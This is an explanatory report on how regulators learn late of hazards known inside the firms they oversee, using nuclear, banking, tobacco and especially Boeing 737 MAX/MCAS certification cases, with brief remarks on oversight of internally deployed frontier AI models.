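# How regulators learned late of hazards inside the firms they oversee, and what this means for frontier AI

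## How a regulator finds out what a company knows

A regulator is a public body with legal power over how firms in an industry behave. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has this power over American aircraft makers, as the Federal Reserve does over many American banks. Regulators need facts about these firms, such as what a product does when it fails, how much a bank could lose in a bad week, or which test gave a bad result. Most of these facts arise inside the firm, so the firm has them first. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a dealing knows relevant things that the other does not. The knowledge lag is the time between when a firm learns of a hazard and when its regulator does, and people can get hurt during that time.

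*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a law-review article on how agencies get facts out of industry, explains why a firm knows more about its hazards than its regulator does. A firm tests its own products, takes complaints from customers and workers, and owns the production process. IBM, for instance, built databases of the chemicals in its plants, its employees' exposure to them and those employees' medical histories. Tobacco companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical companies about the health risks of vinyl chloride, decades before government did or could have. Firms usually have an even larger advantage in knowledge of remedies, so an agency that has learned of a hazard often has to ask the same firm what a fix would involve.

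Firms also have reasons to keep quiet. Silence has almost no downside, a firm cannot take a disclosure back, and the regulator may later use what it learns to write a stricter rule.

### The channels

Much of what regulators learn from companies comes in required filings. Coglianese and colleagues cite an estimate by the White House budget office that 38.4% of the federal government's authorised information requests were mandatory, while another 39.7% were conditions for getting or keeping some benefit, such as a licence. Filings bring in detail from every firm, including those with bad news, but firms answer only what the form asks. The regulator has to know beforehand what to ask, and it can rarely tell a partial answer from a full one. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered to waive penalties for companies that had failed to hand over studies of toxic substances, companies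 sent in 11,000 old studies.

Inspection can turn up things that nobody in the firm thought to write down. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to inspect cigarette plants in the 1990s, and nobody on the team drafting its tobacco rule had been inside one until the head of Philip Morris agreed to a tour. But inspectors tend to find the kind of thing they are looking for. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), one witness argued that examiners at Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender that failed in March 2023, had been assertive enough, but about compliance processes and governance instead of the risks that caused it to fail.

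A regulator's staff who work at a plant see its ordinary running, which a visiting inspector does not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations. A report by Congress's audit office, GAO (2004), includes a picture of the rust and boric acid that the resident inspector saw on top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio during a refuelling shutdown in 2000. Two years later it emerged that acid had eaten a hole there, through the carbon steel to the stainless steel liner. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International put the hole at four inches by five, and six inches deep. Being stationed at the plant allowed the inspector to see the rust, but it does not teach an inspector what such rust means.

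Some regulators delegate checks to a firm's own employees, as the FAA did with Boeing. These employees understand the design, but they work for the company that would lose money if they found a problem.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, the risks uncertain, the checks expensive and the possible harm to third parties high. In aviation, public bodies played a large part in designing the audit and in collecting and judging the evidence. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the public body judged only the auditors. Private auditors can add capacity when there are many audits to do, but they depend on the audited firm for their evidence and do poor work when they share its conflicts of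 interest. The paper describes who audits whom but does not measure how well the regimes work.

A regulator that tests a product directly doesn't have to take the firm's word, but it must be able to get the product and know what to look for. FDA chemists tried to find out whether tobacco companies were adding nicotine to cigarettes. They repeated their tests hundreds of times, then spent weeks looking for mica particles that might have been a source of the nicotine, and found nothing useful. The agency learned more from patent applications, in which the companies had boasted to the patent office about how well they could control nicotine levels.

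A whistleblower can reveal things that no form would capture, such as an objection that a manager overruled. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that the insider must first recognise the problem, understand that it matters to a regulator, and accept a risk to their career even where the law protects them. A regulator therefore cannot control when it will receive this information.

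Rival firms often know about hazards common to their industry. Coglianese and colleagues treat their silence as a game in which each firm does best if all stay quiet. The silence breaks down when the firms' interests differ, for example when one firm can control a risk cheaply and would gain from a rule that burdens its competitors. The Liggett Group, a cigarette maker, released documents on the industry's efforts to cover up the hazards of smoking, and later sought special treatment in the tobacco settlement partly because it had done so. The rest of the industry united, and Liggett did not get its exemption. Rivals are presumably less help with a flaw found only in one company's product, since they can see no more of it than the regulator can.

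The remaining source is accidents, which can alert a regulator to a hazard without anyone's cooperation. But they do so only after the hazard has done harm, and they show the effect without its cause. After a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres, the road safety regulator still had to work out how far heat, underinflation, the tyres themselves or the vehicles were to blame.

Several of these channels open only after a product is released. This matters for frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they can use a model internally before releasing it or without ever doing so, a practice called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper point out that outsiders can learn about a released model without its developer's cooperation, through user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. None of these sources exist for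 a model used only internally, though it may run with fewer safeguards than customers get and with permission to change code or start training other models. Drug companies, by contrast, have to give the FDA their trial protocols before testing begins. Recent AI disclosure rules cover some information about internal use, but a regulator still cannot find out independently which internal models exist or what they can do.

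### Four delays

The time between the start of a hazard and its remedy has four stages, and different people are usually responsible for each. Discovery delay runs from the start of the hazard until someone in the firm recognises it. Disclosure delay runs from then until the firm tells the regulator. Uptake delay runs from then until the official who decides what to do understands the information. Action delay runs from then until someone takes a measure that reduces the danger.

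A hypothetical company makes electric heaters. On 3 March its factory switches to a cheaper thermostat that sometimes sticks. On 12 May a test engineer traces a scorched heater to the thermostat and realizes that it could start a fire. On 30 June the company reports the fault to the regulator in a table near the back of a quarterly return, which an analyst files. On 21 September the official who can order a recall reads a memo about the table and understands the fire risk. The recall begins on 5 October.

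| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 March | 12 May | 70 days |
| Disclosure | 12 May | 30 June | 49 days |
| Uptake | 30 June | 21 September | 83 days |
| Action | 21 September | 5 October | 14 days |

The firm will say the knowledge lag was 49 days, because it told the regulator on 30 June. The official will count 132 days, because nobody who could act understood the problem until 21 September. Both counts are correct, and giving a single figure would hide the disagreement.

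Dates are harder to assign in real cases. If the engineer had thought the scorched heater was only a warranty problem, 12 May would be the day she saw a symptom, and discovery would come later. A meeting or a stern letter ends the action delay only if it makes the heaters safer. The events can also happen in a different order. If a heater had burned down a house in April, the regulator might have learned of the danger before the firm did, and there would be no disclosure delay to measure.

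The last two delays can do serious damage even when a company conceals nothing. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve (2023) found that its supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew (a failure of uptake) and did too little about the vulnerabilities they did identify (a failure of action). The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* gives some of the dates. In November 2021 supervisors were already considering a lower rating for the bank's governance. Federal Reserve Board staff let them hold back the 2021 rating so that they could gather enough support for the downgrade. An examination began in the first quarter of 2022, and on 31 May the supervisors sent the bank three findings that called for immediate attention. The bank closed more than nine months later, on 10 March 2023. A Federal Reserve list of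 open findings also includes one from 2 November 2021 on liquidity risk, the risk of running short of cash to pay depositors.

### Hidden, not required, or not known

Sometimes a regulator learns of a hazard late because the firm hid it, as people tend to assume. The drug company Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to sell the medicine Oraflex, and later pleaded guilty. The drug had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States by the time the company withdrew it.

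In other cases the firm knew about the hazard but had no duty to report it. This can be hard to distinguish from hiding it, as with the EPA's 11,000 studies. Some of the companies claimed they had held the studies back only because the reporting rules were ambiguous until the agency issued new guidance. That may be true of some studies and an excuse for others, and we can't tell from the number of studies alone.

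A regulator may also learn of a hazard late because the firm itself did not know about it. At Davis-Besse, NRC inspectors concluded that evidence of the corrosion had been present since at least 1998 and that the plant's owner had missed several chances to recognise it. By their account, the owner took about four years to discover the hazard and until then had no recognised hazard to disclose. A firm can still be to blame for such ignorance, and can benefit from it if knowing would mean paying for changes.

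An outsider sees the same silence in all three cases. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modeled this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, with consumers as the outsiders. Each firm can pay for a test that reveals *h*, the expected harm from its product, and its profit π(*h*) falls as the harm that buyers expect rises. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with a bad result says nothing. Buyers are only partly suspicious, since the firm may never have run the test. It therefore earns the same as an untested firm, minus the price of the test. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm must publish good and bad results alike. The test is then worth E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]) to it, the average profit with the result public minus the profit when buyers assume average harm. This value is still positive, but smaller than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test.

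So a duty to disclose can lead firms that would have tested and kept quiet to avoid testing at all. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure is clearly better than voluntary disclosure if what firms know is taken as given, but that either can be better once the effect on testing is included. The problem would disappear if government could also require exactly the right tests, but in practice its test rules leave gaps. American bicycle makers, for example, had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and did not have to test how long the cables last. The model concerns buyers with no legal powers, so it applies only partly to regulators, who can demand records and punish omissions. But unless a regulator can tell whether a test took place, it cannot know whether a silent firm is withholding a result or never tested.

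### Reading old warnings

Old warnings look clearer to anyone who dates these delays afterwards, knowing what happened next. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an account of the Davis-Besse near-miss, reports that a task force judged the damage preventable, in part because the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. The same account says that the discovery surprised the regulator and the industry, and that only two such cases had occurred before, both in 1987. Both can be true, because in 2000 the rust was one observation among a great many, and nobody had yet found the hole that would make it important. The Federal Reserve wrote that Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had delayed "even as weaknesses were clear and growing", but it published that judgement seven weeks after the bank failed. It is safer to date an official's understanding from what that person wrote or did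 at the time, and to argue separately for any claim that they should have known.

The other limit is the choice of cases, since investigators reconstruct this sort of timeline mostly for hazards that ended badly. When a warning reached the regulator in time and an official acted on it, there was seldom an inquiry report.

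## Boeing's MCAS software and the FAA before certification, 2012 to 2017

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX airliner on 8 March 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down until the pilots could not recover. Boeing employees had documented MCAS's main weaknesses between 2012 and 2016, while the FAA was still deciding whether to approve the aircraft.

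The fullest account of those years is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is accusatory, but they usually cite the dated email or memo behind a claim. The other main account comes from the Office of Inspector General (OIG), the internal auditor of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The OIG published a timeline in 2020 that starts in January 2012, when Boeing applied for certification, and makes no recommendations. In 2021 it published an audit of how well the certification process had worked.

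### Larger engines and a software remedy

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing had been planning a new aircraft. Then, in the spring of 2011, it learned that American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on the existing 737 instead. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

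The 737 sits close to the ground, and the new engines were too large for the old position under the wing. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up, and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches. The nose now tended to rise in certain flight conditions. This is dangerous because when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, the wing stops producing enough lift and the aircraft stalls.

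Boeing's remedy was MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack rose too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilot. The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS read only one of them. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

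Whether a system may rely on one sensor depends on how bad the failure would be. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, may happen at most once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A "major" failure, one that adds to the crew's work but is manageable, may happen up to once in 100,000 hours. A hypothetical fleet flying 3 million hours a year could therefore have up to 30 major failures a year, but only one catastrophic failure in about 330 years.

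Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. The case for a single sensor therefore depended on pilots' reaction time, for which Boeing had a test result.

### Certifying a changed aircraft

The FAA certified the MAX as a new version of a type it had first approved in 1967. Under a regulation called the Changed Product Rule, the manufacturer in such cases must show that whatever it has changed, and whatever the change affects, meets the relevant requirements. For a significant change, these are normally the requirements in force when the manufacturer applies. It can ask for an exception for areas the change does not affect, or where compliance would be impractical or would not add materially to safety.

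On 30 June 2012, Boeing gave the FAA a list of 201 significant changes from the previous 737. The list briefly mentioned MCAS as one of the software changes to the flight-control system, so the FAA had been told that MCAS existed almost five years before it certified the 737 MAX. On 21 July, the agency ruled that the MAX was a significant change and that current requirements applied unless Boeing won exceptions.

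One of the exceptions Boeing won let it leave out a display that lists faults and helps the crew decide which to deal with first. Newly certified airliners have commonly had such a display since 1982. Adding it to the MAX would have cost money and might have required more training for pilots switching from older 737s. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing discussed "how to structure our cost story" for the FAA and noted that the plan needed the support of the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. The FAA accepted that the display would be impractical. According to the House Transportation Committee, some experts believe the display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

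Experts disagree about how much the Changed Product Rule mattered. An international panel that the FAA convened after the crashes found that the agency had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for individual changes but did not adequately address how changes add up or affect the crew. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts whether certifying the MAX as a new type would have made it safer, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new type would have had to meet many safety requirements that the MAX avoided.

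The engineer's argument seems stronger for the warning display than for MCAS. A new type would have needed modern crew alerting, but it isn't clear that certifying a new type would have forced Boeing to share its simulator results with the FAA. Still, the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations, but two are still listed as open, including an update to the Changed Product Rule.

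### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA has delegated certification work to industry for more than 50 years because it has too few staff to check every part of every aircraft. In 2005 it established the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which took full effect in 2009. The programme allows the FAA to authorise a unit inside a manufacturer to do some of the agency's work. Members of Boeing's unit, then called Authorized Representatives (ARs), were paid by Boeing, worked among its engineers, and decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of Boeing's design met the rules.

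The FAA intended to delegate well-understood and low-risk items and to keep new or safety-critical ones. An item's classification therefore helped determine who would review it. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a mistake that the FAA's acting head acknowledged to Congress in May 2019.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91 and kept 12 for its own engineers. Delegation on this scale was not unusual. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

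The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff to oversee some 1,500 ARs, according to the international panel. Of the staff, 24 were engineers, and only six of those were senior. That is more than 60 ARs for each engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. The Inspector General had reported in 2015 that the FAA's checks on delegated units often found minor problems such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff warned managers that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features.

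The FAA already had reason to doubt that Boeing's ARs were independent. By 2015 it had 13 open enforcement investigations against the company and had found that employees meant to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. Boeing paid $12 million to settle these cases and agreed that the two people at the top of its ODA unit would no longer advocate for the company.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its ARs, and a whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The figures cover only the people who answered, who may have felt more or less pressure than those who did not. The House Transportation Committee notes this in its summary, but in a later chapter it presents the 39% as a share of all Boeing's ARs. The survey also measured whether people felt pressure,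 not whether they approved anything unsafe. But a unit whose job is to tell the regulator about problems can't work well if nearly three in ten respondents fear the consequences of reporting one.

### What Boeing wrote down, 2012 to 2015

On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed two of the company's test pilots about a flight simulator session in which a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause. The pilot had judged the result "catastrophic". The engineer wrote that "the reaction time was long" (Fortune, 2020) and asked about the hazard rating. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to this condition within four seconds.

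The test pilot's slow response deserves to be taken seriously, though a single response doesn't show how often airline pilots would be slow. Boeing could treat it as an extreme case because its own engineering documents described it as slow, compared with a typical reaction of about four seconds. But the pilot was a professional tester in a simulator session on MCAS. An airline pilot would meet the same failure by surprise, with other alarms sounding, and probably without knowing that MCAS existed.

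The House Transportation Committee found the result in at least six internal Boeing documents on MCAS's requirements, dated from 2015 to 2018. At least four ARs knew of it, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing confirmed it had no record of giving the agency any of these documents and said it had no obligation to do so.

Boeing also considered a cockpit warning for when MCAS failed to activate. The idea appears in a design memo of 8 November 2012, a week after the email. Boeing eventually decided against a separate warning and included this failure in an existing alert for the Speed Trim System, an older 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically.

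By June 2013 Boeing employees were planning to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. If they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact", according to the minutes of one meeting. An AR agreed with the plan, according to a 7 June email summarising the meeting. The committee found no evidence that the AR told the FAA about the reasoning behind it.

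Training mattered because Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million with Southwest alone.

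The description was not strictly false, since both functions move the same part of the tail. But it made MCAS sound like a small change to a function the FAA had long known about, so officials had little reason to ask about it.

On 17 December 2015, an authorized representative (AR) asked colleagues in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Boeing nonetheless delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on a single sensor, a weakness that later contributed to both crashes.

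### The redesign of March 2016

Early flight tests showed that the MAX did not handle well enough near a stall at low speed. Boeing already had a system that pushed the nose down at high speed, and extended it to low speeds. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the change in March 2016.

The stabilizer has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, because less air flows over it. The New York Times investigation *Boeing Built Deadly Assumptions Into 737 Max, Blind to a Late Design Change* (Nicas, Kitroeff and colleagues, 2019) described how much this changed MCAS.

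| | First design | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| When MCAS could act | High speed | High and low speed |
| Largest single movement of the stabilizer | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| What triggered it | High angle of attack together with a high load on the aircraft (g-force) | At low speed, high angle of attack alone |

The new limit was more than four times the old one. The change of trigger also mattered, because one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now activate MCAS at low speed, including just after take-off. The first design had also required a separate instrument to register a high load.

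The software could also act more than once. Each push lasted up to about ten seconds, and if the pilots stopped it with the trim switches on their control columns, the software could start again five seconds after they let go. The stabilizer can move a little under five degrees nose-down, so two full pushes that nobody countered would take it nearly to its limit. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would stop the first push before it was half done, while one who took ten seconds, as the test pilot did in 2012, would let it finish.

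The version of Boeing's safety assessment that FAA engineers had seen gave the limit as 0.6 degrees, so the FAA had reviewed a weaker system than the one it eventually certified. The House Transportation Committee found that, after the redesign, Boeing did not re-evaluate MCAS or analyse what would happen if one or more components failed. Nicas and colleagues reported that the FAA's rules did not require the agency to take a second look, because the redesign did not affect how the aircraft behaved in extreme situations.

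On 30 March 2016, within hours of the redesign's approval, Mark Forkner, then Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual that tells pilots how the aircraft's systems work. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request, though the timing looks suspicious.

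More warnings followed a test flight on 13 June 2016, during which MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabilizer. Two days later an AR raised concerns about this and about faulty sensor readings, but his colleagues, especially the test pilots, discounted his concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. On 20 June a colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight the system and over time end up "in a large mistrim". The stabilizer would then be far from where it should be, which is close to what happened in the crashes.

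Some of the people in charge at Boeing knew less than the people who wrote these emails. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised. If his account is accurate, the chief engineer approved the redesign without the facts needed to judge it, all of which others at Boeing had.

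### Who in the FAA knew

At least three groups in the FAA dealt with MCAS. Flight-test staff took part in testing the aircraft. Certification engineers judged whether its systems met the rules. The Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training pilots needed and what their manuals had to cover.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew before certification that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. Key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the Department of Transportation OIG that they did not know. The information was therefore held only by staff who neither decided on training nor approved the safety assessment. The resident inspector at Davis-Besse was similarly able to see the rust but did not recognise what it meant, though in the FAA's case another office needed the information.

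Little in the process would have brought the information to the certification engineers or the training officials. Boeing did not send the engineers a revised safety assessment, and the training officials had no reason to ask about a system that Boeing had presented as part of Speed Trim. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that communication gaps had further hindered the process.

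When the House Transportation Committee requested records, the FAA found 234,425 emails containing the term "MCAS" or "AOA Sensors" from between March 2014 and the day of the first crash. Some will have been duplicates, and others will have concerned only the sensors, so the total doesn't show that anyone understood the danger. But it makes it hard to blame the agency's ignorance simply on a lack of documents.

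In other cases, FAA specialists understood a problem and their managers overruled them. For example, the committee says that senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts in a dispute over the MAX's rudder cables. Better reporting by Boeing would not have changed that outcome, because the specialists already had the information they needed. With MCAS, the FAA never reached such a dispute before it certified the aircraft.

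### Concealment, compliance and the criminal case

In the statement announcing its findings, the House Transportation Committee (2020) accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and gave the ten-second test as an example. The Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. These findings mostly answer different questions. The committee asked whether Boeing held back things that a regulator would want to know, while the OIG asked whether Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules, which did not require Boeing to hand over the test result.

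The committee accepts this last point. It calls Boeing's silence about the test "inconceivable and inexcusable" but grants that the company had no duty to report it, and takes this as an argument for creating one. It also acknowledges that not all of the cases in which ARs failed to inform the FAA broke a regulation. On this evidence the ten-second test belongs with the hazards that a firm knew about and did not have to report. "Concealment" is a better word for the plan of June 2013, since its authors wrote down that they wanted to avoid closer attention. (The committee also applied the word to a sensor alert that did not work on most of the fleet, but Boeing found that fault only after certification.)

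On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group. The two sides signed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day, under which prosecutors would later drop the charge if Boeing kept its promises. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. It also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. The group had then left MCAS out of its final report on pilot training.

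The agreement also limits the charge by stating that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. It adds that while some Boeing employees deceived one part of the FAA, others had told staff elsewhere in the agency about MCAS's wider range of speeds, which fits the Inspector General's finding about the flight-test staff.

In October 2021 a grand jury indicted Forkner. The evidence included a message of 15 November 2016 telling a colleague that MCAS was running at low speed in the simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that he knew from then on that the FAA had wrong information, and that he did not correct it. His lawyers said he had been describing a simulator fault, and that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the redesign. On 23 March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of all four counts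 that went to trial.

The acquittal means that the jury did not find fraud proven. It does not show that the FAA's training officials knew about the redesign, and neither side claimed that they did. If Forkner's defence was accurate, he did not know about it either, although his job was to explain the aircraft to those officials. His part of the case would then be a failure of communication within Boeing, more like Teal's ignorance than a lie.

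The case against the company ended without a trial. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025 the department and Boeing reached a non-prosecution agreement, under which Boeing would spend more than $1.1 billion on fines, compensation and safety. The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Boeing's 2021 admission therefore remains the best evidence that anyone deliberately deceived the FAA. The admission may be true, but Boeing made it to avoid a trial, no court examined whether it was true, and the only jury to hear related evidence acquitted.

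### The four delays

People learned about MCAS's weaknesses at different times, so no single set of dates applies. The table follows two of them up to certification: that a slow pilot response could be catastrophic, and that the redesigned MCAS was more powerful and could activate repeatedly on a false reading.

| Delay | Slow pilot response | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | At least 124 days, from 30 June 2012, when MCAS was already on Boeing's list of changes, to 1 November 2012 | 77 days, from the approval on 30 March 2016 to the AR's concerns on 15 June |
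| Disclosure | Over four years and four months, and still running at certification | Boeing told flight-test staff about the added power before certification. The concerns of 15 June stayed inside Boeing for at least 266 days |
| Uptake | Not begun | Begun for the added power, but incomplete at certification |
| Action | Not begun | Not begun |

The discovery dates are disputable because they mark when an employee put the problem in writing, and the colleagues who answered the June 2016 emails did not accept that there was a danger. If discovery instead requires that someone with the authority to change the design recognised the hazard, Boeing had probably not discovered it by March 2017, and most of the disclosure delay in the right-hand column should be counted as discovery delay. Boeing would then look less dishonest but worse at engineering. This would not excuse its silence about the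 2012 test, which it kept recording in its own documents as potentially catastrophic.

Nobody outside Boeing's test programme was at risk from MCAS until airlines began flying passengers on the MAX in May 2017, so the FAA could still have prevented all of the harm on the day it certified the aircraft. The first MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, 600 days after certification and three days short of six years after the engineer's email. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the ten-second test by then, and the officials who had set the pilots' training still did not know that Boeing had redesigned MCAS.

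## From the first 737 MAX crash to the grounding, and the return of delegated powers

On 28 October 2018, maintenance staff in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement was a refurbished sensor with an error of 21 degrees, which the installation test failed to reveal. On the next flight, to Jakarta, several warnings came on and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported a problem afterwards, but he did not mention in the log the stall warning, which had lasted the whole flight, or that the crew had cut power to the motor.

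The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft, operating as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, 132 days later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

Between the two crashes, the FAA learned much of what Boeing had known before certification and estimated how many more crashes to expect, but it let the aircraft keep flying. Compared with the years before, what happened in these months therefore owes less to the knowledge lag and more to the FAA's own decisions.

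### The AOA Disagree alert

Every MAX was supposed to have a warning for a faulty angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor. The AOA Disagree alert was meant to light up when the left and right sensors' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It had been standard on the previous 737 since 2006, but on most MAX aircraft it did not work.

The House Transportation Committee traced the fault to a software change in 2015. In November 2014 Boeing had told its supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, that the alert must not depend on the AOA Indicator, an optional dial that airlines paid extra for. Collins delivered software that met this requirement. Boeing then reported that the alert could appear even when the sensor data was invalid. Collins fixed this by making the software check for the optional dial before showing the alert. Boeing confirmed by testing that the problem it had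 reported was gone, and accepted the software on 29 July 2015. Nobody at Boeing seems to have noticed that the alert now worked only on aircraft with the dial, fewer than one in five.

Boeing discovered that the alert was missing in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX, and opened a problem report on 10 August. An internal review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the repair could wait for a software update planned for 2020. An AR, one of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, agreed to the delay and did not inform the agency.

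On 5 October an employee argued that Boeing should send pilots a bulletin about what they "may be missing". A colleague recommended a less formal notice to airlines, because Boeing did not consider the fault a safety issue and pilots had no procedure for it. Boeing drafted the notice but never sent it. In August 2018 Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that still described the alert as working. By the time of the first crash, about 200 aircraft, including the one that crashed, were flying without a working alert.

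Boeing told the FAA about the problem only after that crash. Its 6 November bulletin to pilots listed the alert with the words "if the AOA indicator option is installed". A pilot would have had to read this closely to realise that the alert might not work. Boeing took 743 days after accepting the software to discover the problem, and at least another 445, counted from the problem report to the crash, to disclose it.

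Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the alert was not critical to safety. Their position had some support, since the alert called for no particular action by the crew and pilots had other instruments showing that something was wrong. Indonesian investigators nevertheless concluded that its absence had left the pilots less aware of what was happening. The alert might have been most useful after the flight to Jakarta, when it could have directed mechanics to the bad sensor, but the captain might not have reported it, since he left other important symptoms out of his log.

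The AR's decision is harder to defend, even if Boeing was right about safety. In July 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that the safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design it had to work on every aircraft Boeing built. Boeing was therefore delivering aircraft that did not match the design the FAA had approved, and the AR, who was authorised to act for the FAA, knew. The same conversation with an outside inspector would have counted as telling the regulator, but here the information stayed inside Boeing.

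The repair was also easier than the three-year postponement implied. Boeing sent Collins new requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA certified the revised software a little over three months later, on 25 February 2019. Only one aircraft left the factory with the revised software before the grounding.

### What the FAA told pilots and what it learned

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, an order that an aircraft's operators must follow. The agency warned that a false reading from one sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash. It told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the stabilizer's motor, the step that had saved the flight to Jakarta.

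The directive did not mention MCAS. FAA staff had named it in a draft, but the agency removed the name. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the FAA, said that a name missing from pilots' manuals could have confused them in an emergency, and that recognising the runaway stabilizer mattered more than working out its cause. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who specialises in how people use complex systems, disagreed. She told Congress that a faulty sensor gave pilots very different cues from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, so directing them to the runaway stabilizer procedure slowed their diagnosis.

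Dickson's argument is less persuasive because the manuals left out MCAS at Boeing's request, which it made to the FAA in 2016. The agency was now using that omission to justify another. In any case, the silence lasted only three days, until Boeing sent airlines a description of MCAS on 10 November, after many had asked for one. Newspapers reported it within 48 hours.

On 17 December Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on how it had developed and certified MCAS. The company acknowledged that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign and had left false sensor data out of that analysis based on "engineering judgment". Boeing also said its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation. It concluded that none of this broke an FAA rule.

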